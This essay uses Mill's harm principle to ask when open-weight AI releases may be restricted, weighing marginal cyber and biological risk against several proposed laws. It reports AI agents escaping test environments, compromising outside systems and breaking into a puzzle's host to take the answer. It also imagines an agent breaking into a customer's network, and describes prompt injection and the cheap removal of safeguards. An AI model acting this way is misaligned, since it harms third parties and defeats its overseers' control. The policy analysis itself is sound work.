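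A company that runs a model for its customers can keep a record of them, like the register Mill proposed for poison sales. A developer who releases weights cannot keep anything like it. The developer will rarely know of any particular crime, but that ignorance results from how the developer chose to distribute the model, just as a shopkeeper who leaves his arsenic in the street overnight doesn't know who took it because he left it there.

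Honest users also benefit when nobody can watch or refuse them. Happe and colleagues report that after an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face staff wanted to investigate with a closed model. Its safeguards blocked their requests, so they used an open-weight model instead.

None of these features turns enabling harm into causing it, because someone still has to choose to attack. But they do change how much care the developer owes before release. A supplier who can't watch customers or recall the product has to find the serious mistakes before release, without the chance other suppliers have to correct some of them later.

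### When the agent does harm its user did not choose

Happe and colleagues also describe incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did harm that nobody had asked for. During tests of their hacking abilities, the agents broke out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent was supposed to solve a hacking puzzle, but instead it broke into the system running the puzzle and took the answer. Those models were under their developers' supervision, but a released model could behave the same way on a stranger's computer.

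Suppose an accountant downloads a model and asks it to find out why a customer hasn't paid an invoice. The model breaks into the customer's network and damages it. The accountant chose to run the model but not to break in, so no one between the release and the damage chose to do harm. The developer is in much the same position as a writer whose recipe for cleaning fluid has a misprint, and a reader who follows it carefully makes a gas that poisons the neighbours.

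It is less clear whether the developer has done harm or enabled it. Barry and Øverland describe another case in which a rock holds a cart still at the top of a hill. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls down into Bill. They count this as doing harm because removing the rock releases energy already stored in the cart. An agent that tends to break rules in pursuit of its goal is rather like that cart, and the accountant unwittingly removes the rock. But the developer built the cart and left it on the hill. Woollard objects that Barry and Øverland never say what makes a causal process complete outside simple physical cases, and software is far from a simple physical case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woollard's later view that applying the distinction to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

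Whether the developer caused the harm or enabled it matters less in this case. The main reason for treating an enabler more leniently was that someone else chose the harm, and here nobody did. Like the maker of a defective ladder, the developer can't shift the blame to the user.

Other people may still share the responsibility or take most of it:

- The user may notice what the agent is doing and let it continue. Quinn imagines someone on a train who could stop it before it hits a person tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says that he kills that person, because the train acts as his agent. An accountant who sees the break-in begin and waits for the result is in a similar position.
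- A stranger may have redirected the agent. Someone can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it attacks a third party. That stranger has chosen the harm, though the developer may have been careless in releasing a model that was so easy to redirect.
- Whoever built the agent may have given it more access than it needed. A model that can only draft letters cannot break into anything.

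Happe and colleagues suggest that a user who delegates a task remains responsible for what the agent foreseeably does, provided that the model and the tool contain nothing malicious. This is reasonable for a security professional who runs a hacking agent, but harsh on an accountant who has no way to predict that an agent will break into a system, whereas the developer could have tested for that.

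They also argue that a maker's responsibility has limits. Suppose someone builds a hacking agent with the best safeguards available, and a user later plugs in a more powerful model that evades them in a way nobody could have anticipated. It would be unfair to blame the toolmaker for failing to prevent this. The same defence could protect a model's developer, but it is becoming harder for developers of similar models to use because agents have already broken out of their makers' own tests.

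A developer who discovers a danger after release also has a duty that a bystander lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Jason Hanna in which a woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she can only warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him, although someone who had poisoned nobody should save the five. The developer is far less guilty than a poisoner, but has also started something that may hurt people. The developer cannot recall the weights, so warning the people who run them may be the most useful thing left to do.

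### Who answers for a release?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent site, that person is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code. Similarly, a model's developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model answers for what the product can access and which actions need a person's approval, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

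This works well for the accountant's agent, since several people could have prevented the break-in and each can be asked why they did not. It works less well for deliberate attacks. An attacker who downloads a model builds his own agent and sets its permissions himself, so he holds every control that remains after the release. Buytaert accepts that releasing a model that made catastrophic harm much easier could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control, and he would allow a government to block it in an extreme case. He would not block a release to prevent fraud or ordinary abuse. But the developer has the same control in both cases and only the severity of the harm differs, so control alone can't determine when a release is permissible.

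The philosopher Luciano Floridi would spread responsibility more widely. Many people's actions, each morally neutral alone, can combine to cause serious harm. As Happe and colleagues explain, Floridi by default holds everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended. A developer, a toolmaker and a user then can't each avoid responsibility by blaming the others. The default also makes the mill that produced the bomb manual's paper fully responsible. Floridi allows exceptions, so who is held responsible depends largely on what the exceptions are. Happe and colleagues suggest one, saying that contributing to a harm nobody could have foreseen is a weak basis for blame.

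Others would apply the ordinary standard of negligence, under which people answer for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A common reply is that manufacturers don't usually answer for what happens after a customer alters the product. That reply is weaker for open-weight models, because the freedom to alter them is one of the main reasons for releasing them, and developers know that some users will remove the safeguards. Still, foreseeing some harm can't be enough, since anyone who sells a million kitchen knives can foresee a stabbing. To be negligent, the developer must also have taken an unreasonable risk, which depends on Feinberg's questions about how grave and how likely the harm is and how valuable the conduct is.

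Control and foresight together are a better guide to responsibility than either alone. A developer who releases a model after its own tests show that the model can break into hospital networks had both a chance to prevent the harm and a reason to do so. A website that only hosts the file may have had neither the chance nor the reason.

### Would someone else have released it anyway?

A developer might accept all this and still say that holding the model back would be pointless, because a competitor will soon release one just as dangerous. Politicians sometimes defend arms sales in the same way, saying that selling weapons to an oppressive regime is permissible because its victims would be no better off without the sale. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument" and thinks it will often fail.

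The argument that someone else would have done the same harm anyway certainly fails for people who do harm directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and what he did is no less wrong because Hans would have done it.

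In Barry's example, ten people separately dump waste in a river and kill Sally, who lives downstream. The waste from any five of them would have been enough to kill her. If each could escape responsibility because the others would have killed her anyway, nobody would be responsible for her death. The same problem arises when ten developers each release a dangerous model because the other nine will.

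But Barry also thinks that making no difference weakens the reason not to contribute. Suppose one of the ten, Susan, can save two other people by dumping her waste. Barry thinks she may do it if she knows that Sally will die anyway, but not if Sally would otherwise live. Similarly, a developer might need less of a benefit to justify a release that adds nothing to the danger. But replaceability also reduces the benefits. If a competitor is about to release an equally good model, honest users can soon use that one instead.

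Susan also knows what the others will do, but a developer usually has to guess. A competitor may release its model a year later, by which time the hospital could have repaired its network, or may never release it.

A sale may be objectionable even if it makes no difference to the harm. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* argues that a seller who supplies a regime with its instruments of oppression tells the victims that they don't matter. Someone who sells break-in software to a gang insults the gang's targets in the same way. Releasing a general-purpose model is less clearly an insult, because a targeted hospital's own staff can use it too.

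Replaceability is much stronger as an objection to a restriction than as an excuse. Franz deserves punishment even if Hans was waiting to take his place, but keeping Franz at home would not have saved the prisoner. Stopping one more developer prevents very little if an equally dangerous model is already available, just as banning a bomb manual prevents very little if anyone can find it online. Buytaert therefore asks whether blocking a release would reduce the danger or just move access to another country. The objection loses its force if the law also binds everyone who might replace the developer, as a rule against torture binds both Franz and Hans, but a government can't easily bind competitors abroad.

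### What "merely enabling" leaves open

If a developer only enabled an attack, that counts in his favour, but it does not show that the release was permissible. Even Foot and Rickless, who count enabling as a way of allowing harm, don't think that allowing harm is always permissible. Barry and Øverland would require an enabler to make considerable sacrifices to avoid contributing to a death.

A government has more to prove to stop someone from enabling harm than to stop someone from causing it. It can stop a man who is attacking a hospital's network without asking whether his attack has honest uses. To stop a developer from releasing a model that others could use for the same attack, it should show that the danger is serious enough to justify what honest users would lose, and that stopping the release would reduce the danger. That threshold should be lower if the model does most of the attacker's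 work, since more people could then succeed. If a model tends to do serious harm that its users never chose, the developer has no claim to the higher threshold.

Barry and Øverland rank doing, enabling and allowing harm, but they don't say how much more one counts than another. A legislator who accepts their ranking still has to find out how many more attacks a release would make possible, and how bad they would be.

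## How much harm does open release add?

Criminals were hacking, defrauding and blackmailing people long before AI models existed. A government that wants to restrict a release therefore has to show that people would do more harm with the release than without it, not just that someone could misuse the model. This difference is the release's marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed as the test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

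One test of how much harm open release adds has six steps. An assessor names the threat and who poses it, describes how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added harm, and states what remains uncertain. Showing that a model can write convincing scam emails isn't enough, for example, because the model may add very little harm if spam filters catch those emails as readily as ones written by people.

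Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, each about a different threat, and found six of them incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues didn't say they were wrong. How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a world without AI, but hardly any compared with another open model that people can already download.

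Mill's principle needs the same comparison, since a ban that leaves the amount of harm unchanged hasn't prevented any.

### Harm that people have already done

The clearest evidence concerns fake sexual images. People made them with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models add considerably to the risk, because people can adapt such a model to depict a particular person, and others can then use the adapted version without any skill.

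*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Children are already being harmed, so this is "definite damage" in Mill's sense rather than a predicted risk.

But this evidence is about open image models as a group, so it doesn't show that the next one would add much harm. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of models that can run on a phone, and expected people to keep misusing them even if later models had strong safeguards. Banning a new image model would therefore prevent only abuse that the old ones aren't good enough for.

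The evidence about text models is less direct. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models altered specifically for malicious tasks. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Criminals are clearly interested, but neither source shows how many crimes followed or how many would have happened anyway.

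### How far behind are open models at hacking?

More is known about what open models can do. The lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities that Hedlin cites is shorter than the six to ten months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the newer estimate, from July 2026, comes from two kinds of test:

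- **Short tasks.** On 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.
- **Simulated attacks on whole networks.** One of these was a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network would be. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

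Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI uses a different measure from AISI's, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened.

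Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* another of Epoch AI's tests, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. The security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

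In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Their judgement is now out of date, because an open model can both find a flaw and build the attack that exploits it.

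Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though it also helps defenders. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against safeguarded models from Anthropic, the researchers' employer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models.

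A lag of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the debate about restricting such abilities irrelevant. That conclusion seems hasty, since even a short delay gives a hospital time to repair its network.

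### What do tests of biological misuse show?

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 volunteers in the Boston area to pretend to be bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because people's existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause another severe pandemic. Some volunteers knew no biology, and others were graduate students in the subject. Each put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model: one with its safeguards intact and one altered to remove them.

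The model almost always refused with its safeguards in place, and nearly always tried to help once they were removed. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one person came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with the millions of dollars spent training the original model.

The experiment showed that a developer's safeguards gave little protection once the weights were public. It could not measure marginal risk, because the volunteers could also search the web and no group used search alone. Someone who learned a fact from the altered model might have found it just as quickly in a journal. Kapoor and colleagues counted this study among the six incomplete ones. They also cited two studies from 2024 that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those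 studies tested much weaker models than today's. AISI has since reported that models outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work.

OpenAI made a more useful comparison before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking, as an expert attacker with millions of dollars might. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored below o3, a closed model the company already offered. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

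The altered model was generally somewhat better at biology than the other open models. But on most tests, at least one of those models already did about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that even the altered model stayed below the company's "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

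OpenAI was judging its own product, and it measured answers to test questions rather than laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Correcting this flaw would probably strengthen the case for release. Still, the result applies to one model in 2025 and doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe to release.

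Comparing each release only with the open models before it can also miss cumulative risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable alone. If ten developers in turn each raised the risk by 10 per cent, it would end up about 2.6 times as high, though each could truthfully say that they had added little. The warning is notable because Z.ai helped to write the framework.

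### Can safeguards reduce the added risk?

OpenAI was right to test an altered version, because safeguards on open models remain easy to remove. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the methods for reducing the risks of these models "immature". One such method, unlearning, trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers had reversed it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. A year later, Tse and colleagues reported that ten examples could be enough, even if they were unrelated to the dangerous subject.

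Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, seems to work better. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, though a user can still supply the missing information later. Results also vary. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found this made no clear difference to the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on how developers filter the data. They also doubt whether filtering can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending a network.

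### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a rare numerical estimate of the biological risk. It appeared soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The post estimates that open-weight models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years they would kill nobody, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

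The estimate starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase must be over three times as large, or some possible pandemics must be much deadlier than COVID-19. The author says the figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic.

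The added harm also depends on what open release is compared with. The author compares it with a world in which nobody releases such a model openly and closed models have strong safeguards. If the closed models would help terrorists anyway, open release adds fewer deaths.

The author values the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are as large. The author still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open models let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of AI taking over from humans at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction in that risk would save many lives in expectation.

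The harm principle can count this benefit, because the benefit also consists of preventing harm to others. But it is even harder to measure than the biological risk. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, and the author agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The author called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for such releases.

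Others think the estimate exaggerates the danger. Another commenter pointed out that terrorists already have easier ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely use them. The author replied that the estimated probability is so low that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify it.

Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral about open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the first few deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism would frighten governments into acting before anything much worse could happen. He says most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median bioterrorist attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve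 as a warning.

The warning will come too late if developers have already released the weights of a far more dangerous model.

### A worked example

The benefits of a release also have to be measured against what honest users already have, so they shrink if that is just as good. Open models let a hospital analyse patients' records without sending them to another company, and let people adapt a model to a language that big developers neglect. AISI adds that the provider can't later change or withdraw the model.

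Suppose a new model could help someone start an epidemic that would kill a million people. All the figures here are invented. The chance of such an epidemic this year is 6 in 10,000 if the developer releases the weights, and 1 in 10,000 if the developer doesn't and nothing similar is available.

added deaths = (chance with release − chance without it) × deaths in an epidemic

This gives 500 expected deaths (5 in 10,000 times 1,000,000). Suppose the model would also save 300 lives this year by improving medical care. If we count only lives, the release would do more harm than good. The table shows how the result changes depending on what people can already use.

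| Already available | Chance without the release | Added deaths | Added lives saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 more deaths |
| A closed model with strong safeguards | 2 in 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 300 more deaths |
| An open model that is almost as dangerous but less useful | 5 in 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 fewer deaths |
| An equally good open model | 6 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 fewer deaths |

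A substitute can therefore weaken the case for release, as the well-guarded closed model does by already serving most honest users while blocking most criminals. If its safeguards were so poor that the chance without the release was 5.5 in 10,000, the release would add only 50 deaths and save 100 lives. But improving those safeguards would be better than releasing another dangerous model.

Waiting is still better even if a competitor is going to release an equally good open model in six months. In that case, both figures in the first row fall by half, to 250 deaths and 150 lives saved, so the margin is smaller. Waiting becomes much more valuable if defenders use the six months well. The forum author, for example, thinks better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs.

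The result also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the release raised the chance of an epidemic by only 0.5 in 10,000, the first row would show 50 added deaths against 300 lives saved, and the conclusion would reverse. The forum author's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out the publisher's interest in liberty, which Feinberg would weigh.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

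An expected 500 deaths a year could mean that about 500 people die every year, or that a million die once in 2,000 years. The average is the same, but a government would have very different evidence in each case.

Investigators can count harms that happen often. If frauds double after a release while other causes stay the same, they have some evidence of how much the release added. Each case may be terrible for its victim, as with sexual images, but the government can see the problem in the early cases, before most of the damage occurs.

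Counting past events is almost useless for judging how much a release adds to the risk of rare catastrophes. If a release adds 5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that ten years will pass without an extra one. A developer who points to ten years without an epidemic has therefore shown very little, as has a critic who points to a single frightening test. Governments have to rely on estimates of what the models can do, how many people would misuse them and how well defences would work.

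Some hacking falls into each group. A capable model might help with thousands of small thefts and, very occasionally, with an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. The thefts would be some warning of what the model can do, but people could not tell from them how likely the larger attack was.

Alexander's advice to wait for a warning therefore suits frequent harms better than rare ones. Even for frequent harms, the warning can come too late. The evidence about sexual images is now good, but the models used to make them are already on people's own computers.

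## Which restrictions on release would the principle permit?

A government can try to reduce the harm from open models without banning them. It can require developers to warn users, test models before release or pay for damage afterwards. It can also limit who may download the weights, delay the release or require official approval. Each of these measures is coercive, because the government would punish a developer who refused, but some leave people much freer than others.

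The table lists these measures from least to most restrictive. The sequence and harm-prevention readings mostly permit the same ones, so they share a column.

| Restriction | What it can prevent | Whose liberty it mainly limits | Proximate-cause reading | Sequence and harm-prevention readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Accidents | Hardly anyone's | Permits | Permit |
| Testing and disclosure | Releases whose dangers nobody has looked for | The developer's | Probably permits | Permit for capable models |
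| Liability afterwards | Careless releases | The developer's | Permits only for harm no user chose | Permit if the risk was unreasonable |
| Access for identified users | Anonymous misuse | Lawful users' | Permits a record of users, but not refusals | Permit if the danger is serious |
| Delay | Attacks before defenders are ready | Both, for a time | Doubtful | Permit if defenders use the time |
| Licence | Releases that officials judge too dangerous | Both | Forbids | Permit for very dangerous models |
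| Ban | Misuse that depends on the model | Both | Forbids | Permit only in extreme cases |

The entries in the fourth column are for cases where the danger is deliberate misuse. If a model often causes serious harm that its users did not choose to cause, even the proximate-cause reading could allow a licence requirement or a ban.

### Warnings, tests and liability

Mill accepted warning labels on poison, and he gave warnings a similar role in his example of an unsafe bridge. He thought that if a man is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A warning on a model also helps people who want to avoid doing damage. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users can accidentally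 weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further, and that standard tests often miss the change. A school adapting a model for its pupils would want to know that. A warning would not deter a criminal, and a detailed one might even help him choose a model.

Testing does not stop misuse either, but it gives the developer and the government facts to act on. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies mainly on this approach. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to a July summary by Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill's July text (Trahan, 2026), since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to certain disasters, each a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage.

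That definition covers developers who only enable an attack, so it goes further than the proximate-cause reading. But it probably leaves out harms that happen to one victim at a time, such as fake sexual images, even if there are many victims.

Tests also cost money. Mill wrote of taxes on drink that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot pay the higher price. A test that costs millions of dollars would likewise amount to a ban for a university laboratory, though a large company could easily pay for it. Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and has welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable ones. Such an exemption solves most of the problem, but a small developer with a dangerous model would still need help to pay for the tests.

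Testing by the US government is currently voluntary. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes an executive order under which developers may give agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that this was not enough, and asked for binding standards and independent audits. They have a good argument under the harm principle, because developers who decline a voluntary test may be the ones whose models most need it.

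Liability leaves the decision to release with the developer, who has to pay if the release causes harm. It resembles the power to punish, which Mill trusted more than the power to prevent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Even the proximate-cause reading of the principle would permit this liability in a case like the accountant's, where nobody chose the break-in.

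Only the two wider readings allow a developer to be held liable for deliberate misuse by others, if the developer took an unreasonable risk. Even then, liability is not enough for the gravest dangers. No company could pay for an epidemic that killed a million people, and a hobbyist with no money has little to fear from a lawsuit.

Liability can also deter too much. A university that gives away a model's weights could face claims for decades over what strangers do with them, and could never withdraw the model to limit its losses. A legal safe harbour would protect developers from claims over other people's deliberate misuse if they had first taken certain precautions, such as testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Developers would then know in advance what the law required, which they cannot learn from Feinberg's rules about risk. They would also have a reason to test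 thoroughly, because the results would help their defence instead of the claimant's case.

However, any list of precautions may be out of date within months, so a safe harbour might protect a developer who followed last year's list but knew about a new way to turn the model into a weapon. The safe harbour should therefore exclude dangers that the developer knew about and ignored, as well as harm that no user chose. It would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except a criminal with no money. Developers could pay into a fund for those victims without anyone having to show that a particular developer did wrong.

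### Would a poison register work for weights?

In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose a form of identified access for the most capable models. Most models could remain open under their scheme. If a model exceeded a set level of danger but was valuable to science, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. They suggest that developers might also limit some weights to approved uses.

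A developer's record of who downloads a model and what they want it for is much like Mill's register of poison sales. But a poisoner who uses up his arsenic has to go back to a shop, where the shopkeeper will record him again, while someone who downloads a model once can copy it for any number of people and still have it. If one of those people used a copy to attack a hospital, the register would name only the person who first downloaded the model, who may have hurt nobody.

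Restricting the weights to approved users fails if even one of them leaks the weights. If 1,000 users each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak that year. A developer can forbid users to pass the weights on, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such a ban can be enforced. They cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

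Approved access is also a heavier restriction than the register was. Under Mill's scheme, a customer had to state a purpose, but the shopkeeper did not have to approve it. Whoever approves access is more like the doctor whose certificate Mill did not want to require. A self-taught programmer or a journalist investigating the developer might never qualify. Under the harm-prevention reading, the danger must be serious enough to justify turning such people away, and leaks must be rare enough for the scheme to do some good.

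A *sandbox*, which lets people use a model without obtaining its weights, is closer to what Mill wanted. The operator can record every session and exclude particular people. Mill would have allowed such exclusions, because he thought the law could forbid a man who had been violent when drunk from getting drunk again, while leaving other drinkers alone. Similarly, an operator could refuse a convicted hacker and admit everyone else. But a hospital that wants to keep its patients' records on its own computers gains little from a sandbox on someone else's. The register works for AI only when users do not receive the weights, which means the model is no longer open.

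### Delays, licences and bans

A delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, and it burdens honest users only temporarily. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken release, because officials can release a harmless model later but cannot recall a dangerous one. Each delay should have a fixed end date, and any extension should require new evidence. Otherwise officials could turn a series of short delays into a ban without ever having to justify it.

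The two strongest bills would do more than delay releases. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as barring the release of any advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act would set safety standards and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors also want emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

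Requiring a licence and giving officials a power to block releases differ most when officials do nothing. An official can stop a release that needs a licence by never deciding on the application, whereas officials with only a power to block have to act, and the developer can challenge what they did. The harm principle therefore favours a power to block wherever it would protect people about as well as a licence. A licence may still be necessary if officials could not otherwise learn about a dangerous model in time, but they should then have to decide by a deadline.

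Mill supported licensing public houses, but he opposed using licences to make drink scarce. By the same reasoning, officials could refuse to approve a model because it could help someone start an epidemic, but not because they thought there were too many open models.

Some measures restrict release more than they appear to. The AI Kill Switch Act, as described in Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This is a sensible precaution for a company that runs a model on its own machines, but a developer who posts a model's weights cannot shut down copies that other people run. If the requirement extended to those copies, it would ban the open release of every model it covered.

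The same is true of export controls on weights. Posting a file for anyone to download sends it abroad, so a ban on exporting weights is in practice a ban on publishing them. Controls on computer chips instead restrict companies that neither release nor misuse the model, in order to stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous one. These controls can be justified on the harm-prevention reading if they work, but on the sequence reading only if selling the chips counts as part of a sequence that leads to harm. Mill would also have considered the buyers' liberty, since he counted the ban on importing opium into China among the trade restrictions that infringe it.

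US officials have considered measures close to a ban on Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a list that would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. The Treasury Secretary later said the government could impose sanctions.

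Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia both oppose blanket bans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July that stopping American businesses from using open models would not reduce cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This objection is strong under either reading of Mill, because the businesses are not doing the harm and stopping them would not prevent it. Amodei does support chip controls and action against companies that train their models on a rival's outputs without permission.

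Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of open-weight models in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter is titled, warns against "premature restrictions". By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

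Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but not with the suggestion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their agreement that a blanket ban would be a mistake is therefore more persuasive than either company's view of what should replace it.

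A ban on all open models would cover models that sort photographs or translate poetry, so it would fail even the harm-prevention reading of the principle. A ban on one model is easier to defend if tests show that releasing the model would make an epidemic much more likely, nothing similar is available and no milder rule would work. Even then, the ban should end once defences improve or an equally dangerous model is widely available.

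### Should other people be able to veto a release?

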